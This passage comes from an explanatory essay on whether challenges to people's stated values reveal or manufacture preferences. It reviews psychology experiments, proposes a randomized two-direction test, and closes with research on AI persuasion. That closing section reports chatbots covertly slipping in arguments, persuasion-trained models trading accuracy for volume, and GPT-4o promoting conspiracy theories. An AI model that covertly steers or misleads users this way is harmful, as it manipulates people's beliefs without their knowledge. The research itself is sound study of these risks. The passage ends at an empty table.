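Which of these views is correct matters less for recording values than for a theory of self-knowledge. If Anna made an error, her first answer was the right one to record. If she changed her mind, the new preference is real but also manufactured, since she would presumably have defended chocolate just as readily if her mother had heard her correctly. In either case, the conversation did not reveal that she had wanted vanilla all along.

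### Questions that swap nothing

An honest challenge does not misrepresent the person's first answer. When the researcher asks the woman about the dying patient, she knows that she began with "always tell the whole truth", and she can see that the question is pushing her away from it. She can resist, which is difficult for someone who believes a false answer is their own. So although people accept about half of all false answers, this does not mean that an honest questioner could talk half of them out of their views. When Stanley and colleagues openly showed people reasons against their moral decisions, few of those decisions changed.

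The Swedish participants kept most of their unaltered opinions for a week, and people with extreme or confident views were more likely to notice a false answer, so the experiments don't show that people's first answers are worthless. But they do undermine the common practice of checking a second answer by asking the person to explain it. If people can argue sincerely for a view they rejected minutes earlier, a good explanation is poor evidence that they held the view before the conversation, or that the challenge uncovered it.

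Interviewers can also swap answers by accident. In the park, the experimenter summed up each altered view with a question such as "So you do agree that…?", as careful interviewers do to avoid misunderstandings. An interviewer or software that sums up the woman's view slightly wrongly gives her false feedback. (Researchers have also deliberately swapped the choices of annotators who provide human feedback for AI.) Accidental swaps are another reason to repeat people's exact words, as Padesky recommends. The interviewer should also say that the record may contain mistakes, and ask people to correct it before asking for reasons. When an interviewer wants both a second answer and an explanation, the answer should come first, so that the explanation cannot change it.

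## How giving reasons, repetition and pressure change answers

Even without secretly altering people's answers, an interviewer may influence what they say next by asking for their reasons, giving them time to think, criticising their answer, hinting at the expected one or making them choose. Most challenges to a value combine several of these, so it helps to know how each works alone. To study whether choosing changes preferences, psychologists relied for about fifty years on an experiment that could show an effect where none existed.

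### Asking why

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters. Two were art prints by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". One randomly chosen group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and, alone in the room, picked one to take home.

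Of the students who had not given reasons, 95% took an art print, compared with 64% of those who had. A researcher phoned the students an average of 25 days later and asked questions such as whether they had hung the poster up and how much money they would want for it. By these measures, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

Wilson and colleagues think that people often don't know why they like something, so they give reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words, then adopt the attitude those reasons imply. A person who likes a Monet may find it easiest to say that a haystack is a dull subject, and so decide the painting is not very good. In the experiment, students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although hardly anyone in the other group wanted one. After the students took the posters home,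 the reasons presumably faded and their usual taste returned.

Because students were randomly assigned, the experiment is good evidence that writing down reasons changed what they chose. The explanation for their later disappointment is less certain. Under that explanation, students who gave reasons and still took an art print had nothing to regret, yet they also seemed less satisfied than those who took one without giving reasons. These subgroups were small, and they were formed by the students' own choices rather than by random assignment.

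Related findings come mostly from the same research group. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found that students who analysed their reasons for liking various strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters. Disagreeing with experts about jam does not make a student's preferences worse, so the poster study measured satisfaction instead. Another study found that analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot. The poster study showed a similar but less clear difference between students who had taken few art courses and those who had taken many.

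When people are asked to explain their values, they may settle on whichever view is easiest to defend. The woman asked about the dying patient can easily say that lying is wrong, but she may find it harder to explain why she wants to be gentle. Wilson and colleagues note that focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it does not disrupt attitudes in the same way, which is another reason to record her answer before asking her to explain it.

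### Thinking for longer

In the 1970s, the psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues found that thinking can also push people's attitudes further in the direction they already lean, even without new information. In one experiment, people heard a supposed partner who came across as either likeable or unpleasant. Some then thought about the partner while others did a distracting task. Those who thought about the partner liked the likeable one more, and the unpleasant one less, than those who were distracted.

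Tesser's explanation was that people who dwell on something call up thoughts that fit their first impression and reinterpret those that don't. This seems to contradict the poster study, in which thinking moved people away from their usual taste, but the two results are compatible if the effect depends on what comes to mind. Thinking strengthens an attitude when most of a person's thoughts about the subject support the same view. When those thoughts conflict, a search for reasons may turn up some that favour the other side.

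A more extreme answer after a challenge may therefore have nothing to do with the challenger's argument. To check, a researcher could have another group think about the question for the same length of time without hearing the argument. But a preference that has grown stronger is not necessarily manufactured. Someone who goes from mildly to strongly favouring honesty after thinking about it already favoured honesty.

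### Criticising the answer and asking again

The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale measures how easily people give way under questioning. The psychologist Gísli Gudjonsson published it in 1984 for use with witnesses and suspects. An interviewer reads out a short story, asks the person to recall it, and then asks 20 questions, 15 of which are misleading. The interviewer says firmly that the person has made mistakes and must try to be more accurate, then asks all the questions again. The Yield score counts the misleading suggestions the person accepted the first time, and the Shift score counts the answers that changed after the criticism.

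The scale measures memory rather than values. Most people get some facts in the story wrong, so changing an answer may be a sensible response to correction. Nobody else has a record of a person's values against which to correct them, and it is unclear whether someone who gives way about the details of a robbery would also give way about how much they value honesty. The Shift score also includes any answers that people would have changed without the criticism, because the standard procedure has no comparison group that is simply asked the questions again.

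Still, the scale points to a risk in ordinary interviews, where people may take a repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong. Repetition alone may have little effect, as in Boerstler and colleagues' study of kidney patients. But interviewers who repeat a question should explain that they ask everyone twice, and avoid suggesting that the first answer was a mistake.

### Hinting at the expected answer

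In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2019), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth deliberately created demand effects to measure how far people will change their answers to suit a researcher. About 19,000 people took part in online experiments covering 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money, taking risks and working for pay. The researchers told some people that they expected participants to give, invest or work more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. A stronger version of the message began "You will do us a favor if you".

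The weak hints had little effect. The average was 0.13 standard deviations, and the effect was not statistically significant in most tasks. The strong requests had an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. In a task that required effort, the researchers estimated that people valued pleasing them as much as a 20% increase in pay.

The study's *Online Appendix* reports how the same people behaved with and without a prompt. Most of those who changed their behavior did what the researchers seemed to want. When prompted to give more money to someone else, 180 of 266 people gave more and 7 gave less. When prompted to take more risk, 146 of 247 took more and 16 took less.

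Researchers can use deliberate hints to estimate how large a demand effect could be. De Quidt and colleagues measured how much harder people worked when their pay depended on results. Weak hints in opposite directions could change that estimate by only about 11%, so a wish to please could not plausibly explain the whole result. The method assumes that the deliberate hints are at least as strong as any given by accident.

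That assumption is harder to defend when someone openly challenges a value. An interviewer who argues for one side makes the desired answer obvious, which seems closer to asking for a favour than to giving a weak hint. The World Bank's *More experimenter demand effects* also points out that the participants were mostly workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They may resemble the annotators who judge AI answers, but they did not have to disagree with anyone face to face. On the other hand, people may be less willing to please a stranger by changing a moral view than by sharing a little more money.

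A researcher could adapt the method to values by telling a random half of the participants that people usually keep their first answer and the other half that people usually change it, as long as each statement is true of some earlier study. If the two halves differ much less than challenged and unchallenged people do, demand (participants doing what they think the researcher expects) is unlikely to explain most of the change.

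### Arguing for the other side

Some interviewers ask people to argue against their own view. The best-known account of how this affects them is cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957. It holds that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts or actions conflict, and may change an attitude to relieve the discomfort. In a classic test, students write in favour of a policy they oppose. If the theory is right, those who feel free to refuse should move further towards supporting the policy, because they cannot tell themselves they were only following instructions.

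*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated this test with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In nearly every laboratory, the unpopular policy was a rise in the university's tuition fees. Researchers reminded some students that they could refuse to write in favor of it and simply told others to begin. A third group, who could also refuse, suggested other policies for the university to look into. Most students had rated the unpopular policy from 1 to 9 at least a week earlier, and everyone rated it after writing.

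| | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to do so | 0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies | 0.47 |

Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference, so the classic effect did not replicate. The study was based on a 1983 experiment that found a very large effect, 2.4 standard deviations, but had only ten students in each group.

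Writing the arguments accounts for only about half of the one-point change, because the students who wrote about other policies also became slightly more favourable. Their average started at 1.6 on a scale whose lowest point is 1, so ordinary wavering could hardly move their answers anywhere but up. Even the students who argued for the policy ended at about 2.6, still firmly against it.

Critics of the replication point out that the students who were told to write did not feel very constrained. They rated their freedom to refuse at 4.4 out of 9, compared with 6.5 for students who were reminded that they could refuse, so both groups may have felt some dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply that several earlier studies claimed support for the theory even though participants who were told to write felt freer than these students did. *Was this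 Registered Report pilot tested?* objects that the researchers don't mention piloting the procedure. They had tested which topics students opposed, but apparently not whether the whole experiment worked. These doubts are reasonable, and Sleegers and colleagues agree that the result does not disprove the theory.

It is also unclear whether discomfort caused the change. Students who argued against their own view reported more conflict than those who wrote about other policies, but the more conflicted they felt, the less they came to favour the policy. Perhaps the students with the firmest views felt the most conflict. A simpler explanation for the change is that people find some of their own arguments persuasive, which would also fit Olson and colleagues' results with openly hypothetical answers.

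### Does choosing create a preference?

Dissonance theory also predicts that people will like something more because they chose it. Someone who picks one of two posters gives up the other's good points and has to accept the bad points of the one they picked. They can feel better about this by raising their opinion of the poster they chose and lowering their opinion of the one they rejected.

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate several items, choose between two of them, and rate everything again. Over the following decades, dozens of studies found that people rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower the second time, an effect known as spreading. These results seemed to imply that making people choose between two values could create a priority between them.

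Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that the experiment can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change. Their argument assumes that ratings are a noisy measure of what people like and that choices provide further information about it.

Suppose a student's true liking is 6 for poster A and 4 for poster B, and neither changes. Each time she rates a poster, she is equally likely to go one point too high or one point too low. She therefore rates A at 5 or 7 and B at 3 or 5, and a quarter of the time she rates both at 5. When that happens, the researcher sees a tie and asks her to choose. Suppose she picks A, which she really prefers, 80% of the time.

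When she rates the posters again, her errors are new, so A comes out 2 points ahead on average. If she chose A, the chosen poster has gained 2 points on the other. If she chose B, it has lost 2. The average spread is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2

The student's preferences stayed the same throughout, although the chosen poster seems to have gained 1.2 points because of the choice. By chance, her first ratings didn't show a preference she already had, and her choice was evidence of it. A measurement artefact can therefore look like a manufactured preference.

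Chen and Risen found the same mistake in a 2007 study of four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. That study's researchers picked three things a child seemed to like equally, such as three stickers, and let the child choose between two of them. The child then chose between the rejected sticker and the third one. Children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, as if turning it down had made them like it less.

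But the child may have had slight preferences all along. Three stickers, A, B and C, can be ranked in six orders. If the child picks A over B, three orders remain: ABC, ACB and CAB. In two of those three, C ranks above B. If all six orders were equally likely to begin with, we should expect children to choose B over C about a third of the time, even if the first choice didn't change their preferences.

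### Moving the choice to the end

To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen had people rank 15 art prints twice. Half of them, picked at random, chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. Choosing could not have caused any spreading in the second group, because they had not yet chosen when they ranked the prints again and did not know they would have to.

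| Average spread, in places | Chose before second ranking | Chose after second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First study (80 people) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second study (100 people) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In both studies, the print people went on to choose had already moved ahead. In the first study, the difference between the groups was small and could easily have been due to chance. People made 12 choices and knew they would receive only one of the chosen prints, so they may not have felt much need to justify any single choice. In the second study, they expected to receive whichever print they chose, and the difference was a full place, though not quite statistically significant (*p* = .06).

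Chen and Risen also offered a proof that fixed preferences will always produce positive spreading under their assumptions. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that this is not true in general, although it does hold when the first ratings are equal. The student in the example shows why. Suppose she first rates A at 7 and B at 3. Her errors have exaggerated the gap, which will shrink from 4 points to 2 on average when she rates the posters again. If she still picks A 80% of the time, the average spread is

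0.8 × (2 − 4) + 0.2 × (−2 + 4) = −1.2

This time the chosen poster seems to fall relative to the rejected one. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that the usual experiment is flawed, but argue that a bias that can go in either direction would not explain why so many studies found positive spreading. Their argument is only a partial defence, because researchers usually ask people to choose between similarly rated items, and in this example those are the pairs that produce positive spreading.

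Studies that avoid this artefact provide better evidence. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. They found that choosing changed preferences by an average of 0.40 standard deviations, with no sign that unpublished studies with null results explained the effect. The artefact seems to have exaggerated a real effect. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, for example, people's ratings of holiday destinations changed after they made a blind choice, which their existing preferences could not have guided.

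Making a choice doesn't always change what people prefer later. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) randomly paired a lottery with one that was obviously better or obviously worse, to control whether people took the original lottery or turned it down. People then chose between the original lottery and a new one, with real money at stake. They picked the original almost equally often whether they had previously taken it or turned it down.

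The early choices in that experiment required no sacrifice, so people had nothing to justify. Lotteries with stated odds and prizes also leave less room for reinterpretation than holidays do. Choices between values usually involve a sacrifice and leave plenty of room for reinterpretation, so they may be more like choices between holidays, but none of these experiments tested that.

Suppose a man rates honesty and kindness as equally important, chooses kindness in a dilemma, and afterwards rates kindness higher. The dilemma may have changed his priorities, or his choice may have shown which way he already leaned. A researcher can measure the dilemma's average effect by having a random half of the participants give their second ratings before they face it. If those ratings favor the value they later choose by as much as the other half's do, the dilemma did not cause the shift.

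## Tests that separate a revealed preference from a manufactured one

Random assignment can show whether a dilemma changed people's ratings. The two-direction test uses random assignment to show whether people's answers depend on the direction of a challenge, as manufactured preferences do and revealed ones don't.

### Four groups

Suppose a researcher asks 800 people whether an AI assistant may leave out what a dying patient has not asked about (answer A) or should tell the patient everything it knows (answer B), and 60% choose A. Two weeks later, the researcher divides them at random into four groups of 200 and asks again:

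- The plain re-ask group simply answers the question a second time.
- Another group first hears a challenge towards A, about a frightened patient who only wants to know what the coming weeks will be like.
- Another hears a challenge towards B, about a patient who never learned how little time he had and died without saying goodbye to his brother.
- The last group hears both stories, half of them in each order.

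Everyone in a group hears the same argument, including people who already agree with it. If only those who disagreed heard it, every random change of answer would count as a success for the argument.

The steering gap is the share choosing A after the challenge towards A, minus the share choosing A after the challenge towards B. Here are two invented results:

| Share choosing A | Large gap | Small gap |
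|---|---|---|
| Plain re-ask | 60% | 60% |
| After challenge towards A | 80% | 73% |
| After challenge towards B | 45% | 71% |
| Steering gap | 35 points | 2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 26 to 44 points | −7 to 11 points |

The confidence interval allows for the luck of who landed in which group. If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the shares choosing A after each challenge and *n* is the number of people in each group, it is

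(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) ± 1.96 × √[*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)/*n*]

For the large gap, this gives 0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.16/200 + 0.2475/200), or 35 points give or take 9.

The researcher can conclude from the large gap that the direction of the challenge decided many people's answers, probably at least a quarter of them. It would be wrong to report that "80% of people support leaving things out once they think about it", because 55% oppose it once they think about the other story.

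From the small gap, the researcher can conclude that direction made little difference on average, but not that it made none, because a gap of 10 points would still fit the data. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 1,700 people per group, so it is best to decide in advance how small a gap counts as agreement.

Taken together, the two challenged groups ended 12 points above the group that was simply asked again, with an interval of about 4 to 20 points, so the challenges did change answers. Even the story meant to favour B seems to have moved people towards A, perhaps because either story made them picture a real patient for the first time, or because they thought about the question for longer.

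### How many people did the challenge steer?

Each person hears only one side, so we can't observe what they would have said after hearing the other. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) infer preferences from the group totals. In their example, 40% of an internet company's customers share their data with it when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out to refuse. Suppose making an option the default never leads anyone to reject it. Then the 40% who opt in would have agreed under either policy, and the 35% who opt out would have refused under either. The other 25% go along with whichever default they are given. Among the 75% whom the default does not affect, 53% (40 out of 75) want to share their data.

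The same reasoning applies to the large gap. The 45% who chose A after the challenge towards B would have chosen A after either challenge, and the 20% who chose B after the challenge towards A would have chosen B after either. The remaining 35% would have chosen whichever option the challenge favored. Among the 65% whose choice didn't depend on the challenge, 69% chose A. The data don't show what the other 35% prefer, so the share of the whole group that prefers A could be anywhere from 45% to 80%.

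People who are easy to steer on honesty may want something different from those who aren't, so we can't assume that the steered people would also split 69 to 31. When Goldin and Reck studied enrolment in a company pension, they found that employees whom the default swayed more easily were also more likely to prefer enrolling.

One way to learn what some of the people who follow the story prefer is to vary how easily people are swayed without changing what they want, for instance by rushing them or making them remember a ten-digit number. Suppose the 80% and 45% who chose A after the two stories were in a hurry, and that with plenty of time the figures are 78% and 57%. The share who would choose A whichever story they heard has then risen from 45% to 57%, and the share who would choose B has risen from 20% to 22%. So of the 14 in every 100 who stopped following the story once they had time,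 12 chose A. This works only if extra time makes people harder to sway without changing what they prefer. That is plausible for a pension choice but more doubtful for a moral question, since thinking about an attitude can make it more extreme.

### People who move the other way

All this arithmetic assumes that nobody reacts against the story. If some people do, a small gap can hide a great deal of steering. The 73% and 71% could come from a group in which, out of every 100 people,

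- 44 choose A after either story,
- 29 choose whatever the story favours, and
- 27 choose the opposite of what the story favours.

If 44 of 100 people choose A whichever way they are challenged, 29 follow the challenge, and 27 go against it, then 73 choose A after a challenge towards A and 71 choose A after a challenge towards B. The gap is only 2 points, even though the direction of the challenge decides the answers of 56 people. Goldin and Reck point out that when some people go against the challenge, most people may prefer one option even though most choose the other in both groups. Here, as few as 44% might really prefer A.

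That many contrarians seem unlikely. When de Quidt and colleagues openly asked people to take more risk, very few took less. But a stranger's moral argument may annoy people more than a request about a lottery does. The researcher can use people's first answers to look for contrarians. If people who first chose B switch to A more often after a challenge favouring B than after simply being asked again, the challenge, or the extra thinking that came with it, moved some of them away from B.

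Non-attitudes can also produce a small gap. If 44 of every 100 people had settled on A and the other 56 tossed a coin whatever they heard, both challenged groups would end with about 72% choosing A. The stories would have steered nobody, but they would not have revealed much either. If the challenged groups were asked once more, with no new story, only about 72% of people would repeat their answer. A small gap is evidence of a revealed preference only when people also give the same answer when asked again.

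### When both groups are wrong together

Two groups can agree because both stories leave out the same fact. For example, both might omit that the assistant's forecasts about this disease are often wrong. People who knew that might think differently about telling the patient everything, but comparing the two groups would not show this.

In a similar example from Goldin and Reck, people choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and the researcher varies which is the default. Some people take the money now whichever option is the default. If they are giving in to an impatience they would rather not have, they choose consistently because they make the same mistake both times. A researcher can detect a shared influence only by varying it, for instance by telling a random half of each group how often the forecasts are wrong.

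The questioner can also influence answers to both stories. An interviewer who thinks patients have a right to know everything may show it while reading either story aloud. Researchers could detect this effect by randomly assigning participants to several interviewers with different views. Written stories remove tone of voice, but if one person wrote both, they may still share that person's assumptions. It would be better for supporters of each side to write their own.

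### When a gap comes from the arguments

A large gap may reflect the quality of the stories rather than how settled people's views are. *The Limits of Deliberative Discussion* models a single exchange of arguments and tests the model in a French survey. It assumes that the arguments on opposing sides are equally good, and describes this as common in real life. That may be true of a long-running public debate, but it is a risky assumption about two stories a researcher has just written.

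Asking people to rate the stories helps only a little because, as Stanley and colleagues found, people tend to favour arguments for their own side. The researcher would need ratings from equal numbers of supporters of A and B. It is more reliable to collect perhaps ten arguments for each side and give each person one at random. The researcher can then see whether the gap depends mainly on one very moving story.

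Each story also gives people only half of what they might want to know, so some change of mind is reasonable. Suppose 80% of the people who hear only the case for A choose A, compared with 45% of those who hear only the case for B. Among people who hear both, 76% choose A, whichever story comes first. The case for A then seems to persuade people even when they also hear the case for B, and those who heard only the case for B were probably missing something that matters to them.

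But suppose 70% choose A when its story comes last and 54% when it comes first. People then seem to favor whichever story they heard last, and the combined figure of 62% is only an average of the two orders. With only 100 people hearing each order, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 29 points, so a researcher who cares about order should make the group that hears both stories larger than the others.

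### Asking again after some weeks

A lasting change doesn't prove that a challenge revealed what someone really wanted, though people often treat it as proof. If the researcher in the two-direction test asked all four groups again a month later and the gap had only shrunk from 35 points to 30, the steering would have lasted, since the groups differed only in which story they were randomly assigned. The Swedish participants who accepted false records of their own answers still leaned towards those false answers a week later.

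A later survey is more informative when the researcher compares the groups. If both challenged groups return to 60%, level with the plain re-ask group, the stories had only a passing effect. If both stay near 72% while the re-ask group stays at 60%, that is better evidence that people had thought of something that mattered to them, although the result could also be due to a fact that both stories left out.

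The later session should begin with the original question, before any reminder of the stories. Benjamin and colleagues asked students to make their investment choices again before showing them any contradictions. They invited 275 students back for about $40 each, and 237 came. Many studies will lose more people than that. If people who disliked being argued with stay away, those who return will look more persuaded than the full sample was, so the researcher should check whether similar numbers dropped out of each group.

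### Related answers and behaviour

If an answer comes from a person's existing commitments, it should fit their other answers. But people who have just changed one answer may adjust others to match, as people did when they judged the Switch dilemma to fit their verdict on Push. The researcher should therefore ask about related cases before the challenge, such as whether a doctor should mention a frightening but unlikely complication without being asked.

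The plain re-ask group then shows which earlier replies usually go with A and which with B. If people in both challenged groups tend to settle on the answer their own earlier replies predict, the challenge probably helped them apply something they already believed. If the story predicts their answers and their earlier replies don't, the answers more likely came from the story. The check will misjudge some people. A nurse might have a special reason for treating the dying differently, and her answer would still be her own even though it seemed not to fit the rest of her views.

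Behaviour can show whether people meant what they said. A researcher could lend participants an AI assistant for a month and let them choose how frank it should be about bad medical news. Someone who argued for full disclosure and then picks the gentlest setting may have been trying to please the interviewer, or may want one thing for other people and another for themselves. But behaviour doesn't show where a preference came from. People who join a pension scheme commit real money, yet the default can change who joins.

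### Letting people change either side

A neutral revision stage also helps. When people find that their answer conflicts with a principle they hold, the one they keep is some evidence of which commitment is firmer. Benjamin and colleagues also gave students several chances to reconsider within a session, and found no sign that their choices moved one way and then back. We would expect this if the students were settling on an answer, but a steady hint that their answers ought to match could also have produced it.

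Some people will fit neither explanation. In Herweg and colleagues' experiment, about 16% of cases had no clear interpretation. Some people kept endorsing a rule while breaking it, and others changed their choices to fit a rule they still declined to endorse. Researchers invent data if they force such people into the categories "made a mistake" or "meant it".

Even when participants are free to revise either their principle or their judgment about a case that conflicts with it, the one the researcher questions first can still affect which they revise. To measure this effect, the researcher could show a random half of the participants the principle first and the other half the case first. If each half tends to give up whatever it saw first, their revisions depend partly on the order.

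### Telling people what happened

The most direct check is to tell people how their answer changed and ask whether they stand by it. A researcher might tell a woman that she first chose option B, that she switched to A after a story about a frightened patient, and that this story was picked at random from a pair. She then reads the other story and asks the researcher to record her first answer, her second answer, or "undecided".

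Once everyone has done this, the researcher can recalculate the steering gap. If it falls from 35 points to 3, people had mostly been missing the other side of the argument. If it falls only to 25, many people are standing by answers they reached by chance. They may be sincere, and the preference may now be their own, but the researcher can't claim that they already had it.

This check has its own biases. People may stick with their latest answer to avoid looking weak, or return to their first to show that they can't be pressured. The explanation is also a new challenge, so it should be worded as carefully as the stories.

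### When the second answer deserves more weight

Economists face a similar problem when they ask whether a government should override people's choices, for example by taxing sugary drinks. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) used experiments with more than 4,000 people to test three ways of identifying choices that people could have made better.

They separate understanding the options from deciding what matters and from picking the option that serves it best. Evidence can show that a person misunderstood the options. But if someone knows exactly what sugary drinks do to their health and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further fact can prove them wrong. Similarly, a researcher can show that the woman misunderstood what the assistant would do, but not that she cares too much about honesty.

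Bernheim and colleagues first tested people's understanding. In their main experiment, 999 people chose between bags of tickets. In some tasks, the bags were lotteries. In others, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, which people had to work out from a formula, so one bag was worth more. Some participants filled in a table of the chances and payments before each choice. In the tasks without risk, they picked the better bag 97% of the time when their table was right and 65% when it was wrong. So a wrong table was a good reason to distrust a choice, although about a quarter of the bad choices came with a correct table.

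Low confidence was a much poorer guide. In a follow-up, 600 people explained why they were less than fully confident in some of their choices. Only 22% of the lottery choices had a main reason suggesting that the person might have chosen badly, such as not having understood the options. For half, a main reason was that the chosen option was risky. The woman may likewise be unsure because the question is hard, rather than because she suspects her answer is wrong, so low confidence alone doesn't justify replacing her answer.

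The third method is to check whether people show the same pattern of choices in a task that has a right answer. If they favour the "safe" bag even when no bag involves risk, their caution about lotteries might be a mistake too. But many people had thought the riskless bags were lotteries, and the pattern largely disappeared when the instructions stressed that there was no risk. So finding a similar-looking error in a logic puzzle does not show that people's moral answer is an error.

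These results support giving the second answer more weight when the challenge corrected a misreading of the question or supplied a relevant fact the person lacked. For example, the woman may have thought that "leave out" meant the assistant would refuse to answer if the patient asked. The researcher can check for this by asking a few factual questions before and after the challenge. The researcher should correct the mistake without also arguing for one side, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the correction or the argument changed her answer.

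If there was no misunderstanding, the case for her second answer depends on the conditions in which she gave it. Benjamin and colleagues argue that reconsidered choices come closer to what people would want after full deliberation and without errors. They admit that this may fail, because improving only some of the conditions does not always bring the answer closer to the ideal one. For instance, more time to think is an improvement, but less clearly so when the person spends it considering only one side's story.

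The question's wording influences the first answer too, but the researcher has had less chance to influence it than the second. Bernheim and colleagues want strong evidence before anyone overrules a person's choice, and think it worse to call a sound choice mistaken than to miss a mistake. The same standard seems right here. If the two challenged groups end up close together, the answers are steady, and the person stands by the new answer after hearing both sides, the researcher can give the second answer priority. Otherwise, the researcher should keep both answers and the challenge between them on record. For the group as a whole, the researcher should report the range from 45% to 80% alongside the result for people who heard both stories.

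Any such verdict applies only to the question the researcher tested. Bayle and colleagues reviewed 86 papers that cite Nielsen and Rehbeck's study and found that 55 used it as evidence or motivation for treating broken rules as mistakes. Few checked whether the result held for each rule, although it clearly held for only two of the six. A researcher who finds a small steering gap on honesty with dying patients would have to repeat the test on privacy before trusting second answers about it.

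## What happens to people's views when an AI argues with them

Repeating the two-direction test on privacy and a hundred other questions would take many interviewers, but an AI could do their work. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can argue either side of almost any question with thousands of people at once. Researchers have begun to measure how this affects people's answers.

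### Open arguments and hints

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In August and September 2026, one group's chatbot slipped in arguments against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed it. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

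The hints moved people 0.034 standard deviations towards the side the chatbot favoured, and the single open argument moved them 0.36. In a vote on the proposal, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hints had such a small effect partly because 40% of people never received one. An interview about someone's values is closer to the open argument, because the interviewer chooses the topic.

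Like the Osnabrück researchers, Velez and colleagues argued against whatever each person already thought. Supporters of a basic income became less supportive after hearing the case against it, and opponents became less opposed after hearing the case for it. Unlike the Osnabrück study, this one had a comparison group, who answered the same questions before and after a chat about autumn, so ordinary wavering can't explain the result.

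Some of this may be a demand effect, because people answered straight after the conversation and could easily tell that the AI wanted to persuade them. De Quidt and colleagues got a larger effect just by asking people for a favour.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders, including four world champion debaters. In typed conversations of about 14 minutes, the AI raised people's agreement with a British policy proposal by about 13 percentage points, and the elite debaters raised it by about 8. In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders.

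The 1.9 points are hard to explain as politeness. The other 11 could have come from politeness, or from arguments that people found convincing at the time and then forgot. The persuaders also argued only for the side of each issue that the debaters had picked as the easiest to defend, so we don't know where the same people would have ended up after hearing the opposite case.

### More claims, less accuracy

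The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

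Across the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims people heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by many of the same researchers, had already found this pattern with 19 models, 707 political issues and almost 77,000 people. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both mattered more than model size or tailoring arguments to the person. These methods worked mainly by getting models to present more information, and where they increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

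The woman asked about the dying patient might therefore change her answer because an AI has made dozens of claims about hospices that she can't check. An AI interviewer should make one short point at a time, and the researcher should check the AI's factual claims before using her second answer.

### Conspiracy theories

The clearest evidence that facts can persuade people comes from studies of false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories they had named themselves, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Many researchers had assumed that evidence would barely change such beliefs. The original effects were unusually large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues cite an average of 0.45 across nine trials.

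In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) later tested which part of the conversation matters by varying it for 2,193 people, using GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The effect persisted when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or replaced the exchange with one tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned argument.

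*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that AI conversations also reduced belief in new conspiracy theories in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. One to two months later, some analyses, but not all, found that people were less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories.

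A model can argue for a conspiracy theory just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for it or against it. This is a two-direction test, although the researchers don't call it one. Here is how far people's belief moved on a 100-point scale in three of the experiments:

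| Version of GPT-4o | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | Steering gap |
|---|---|---|---|
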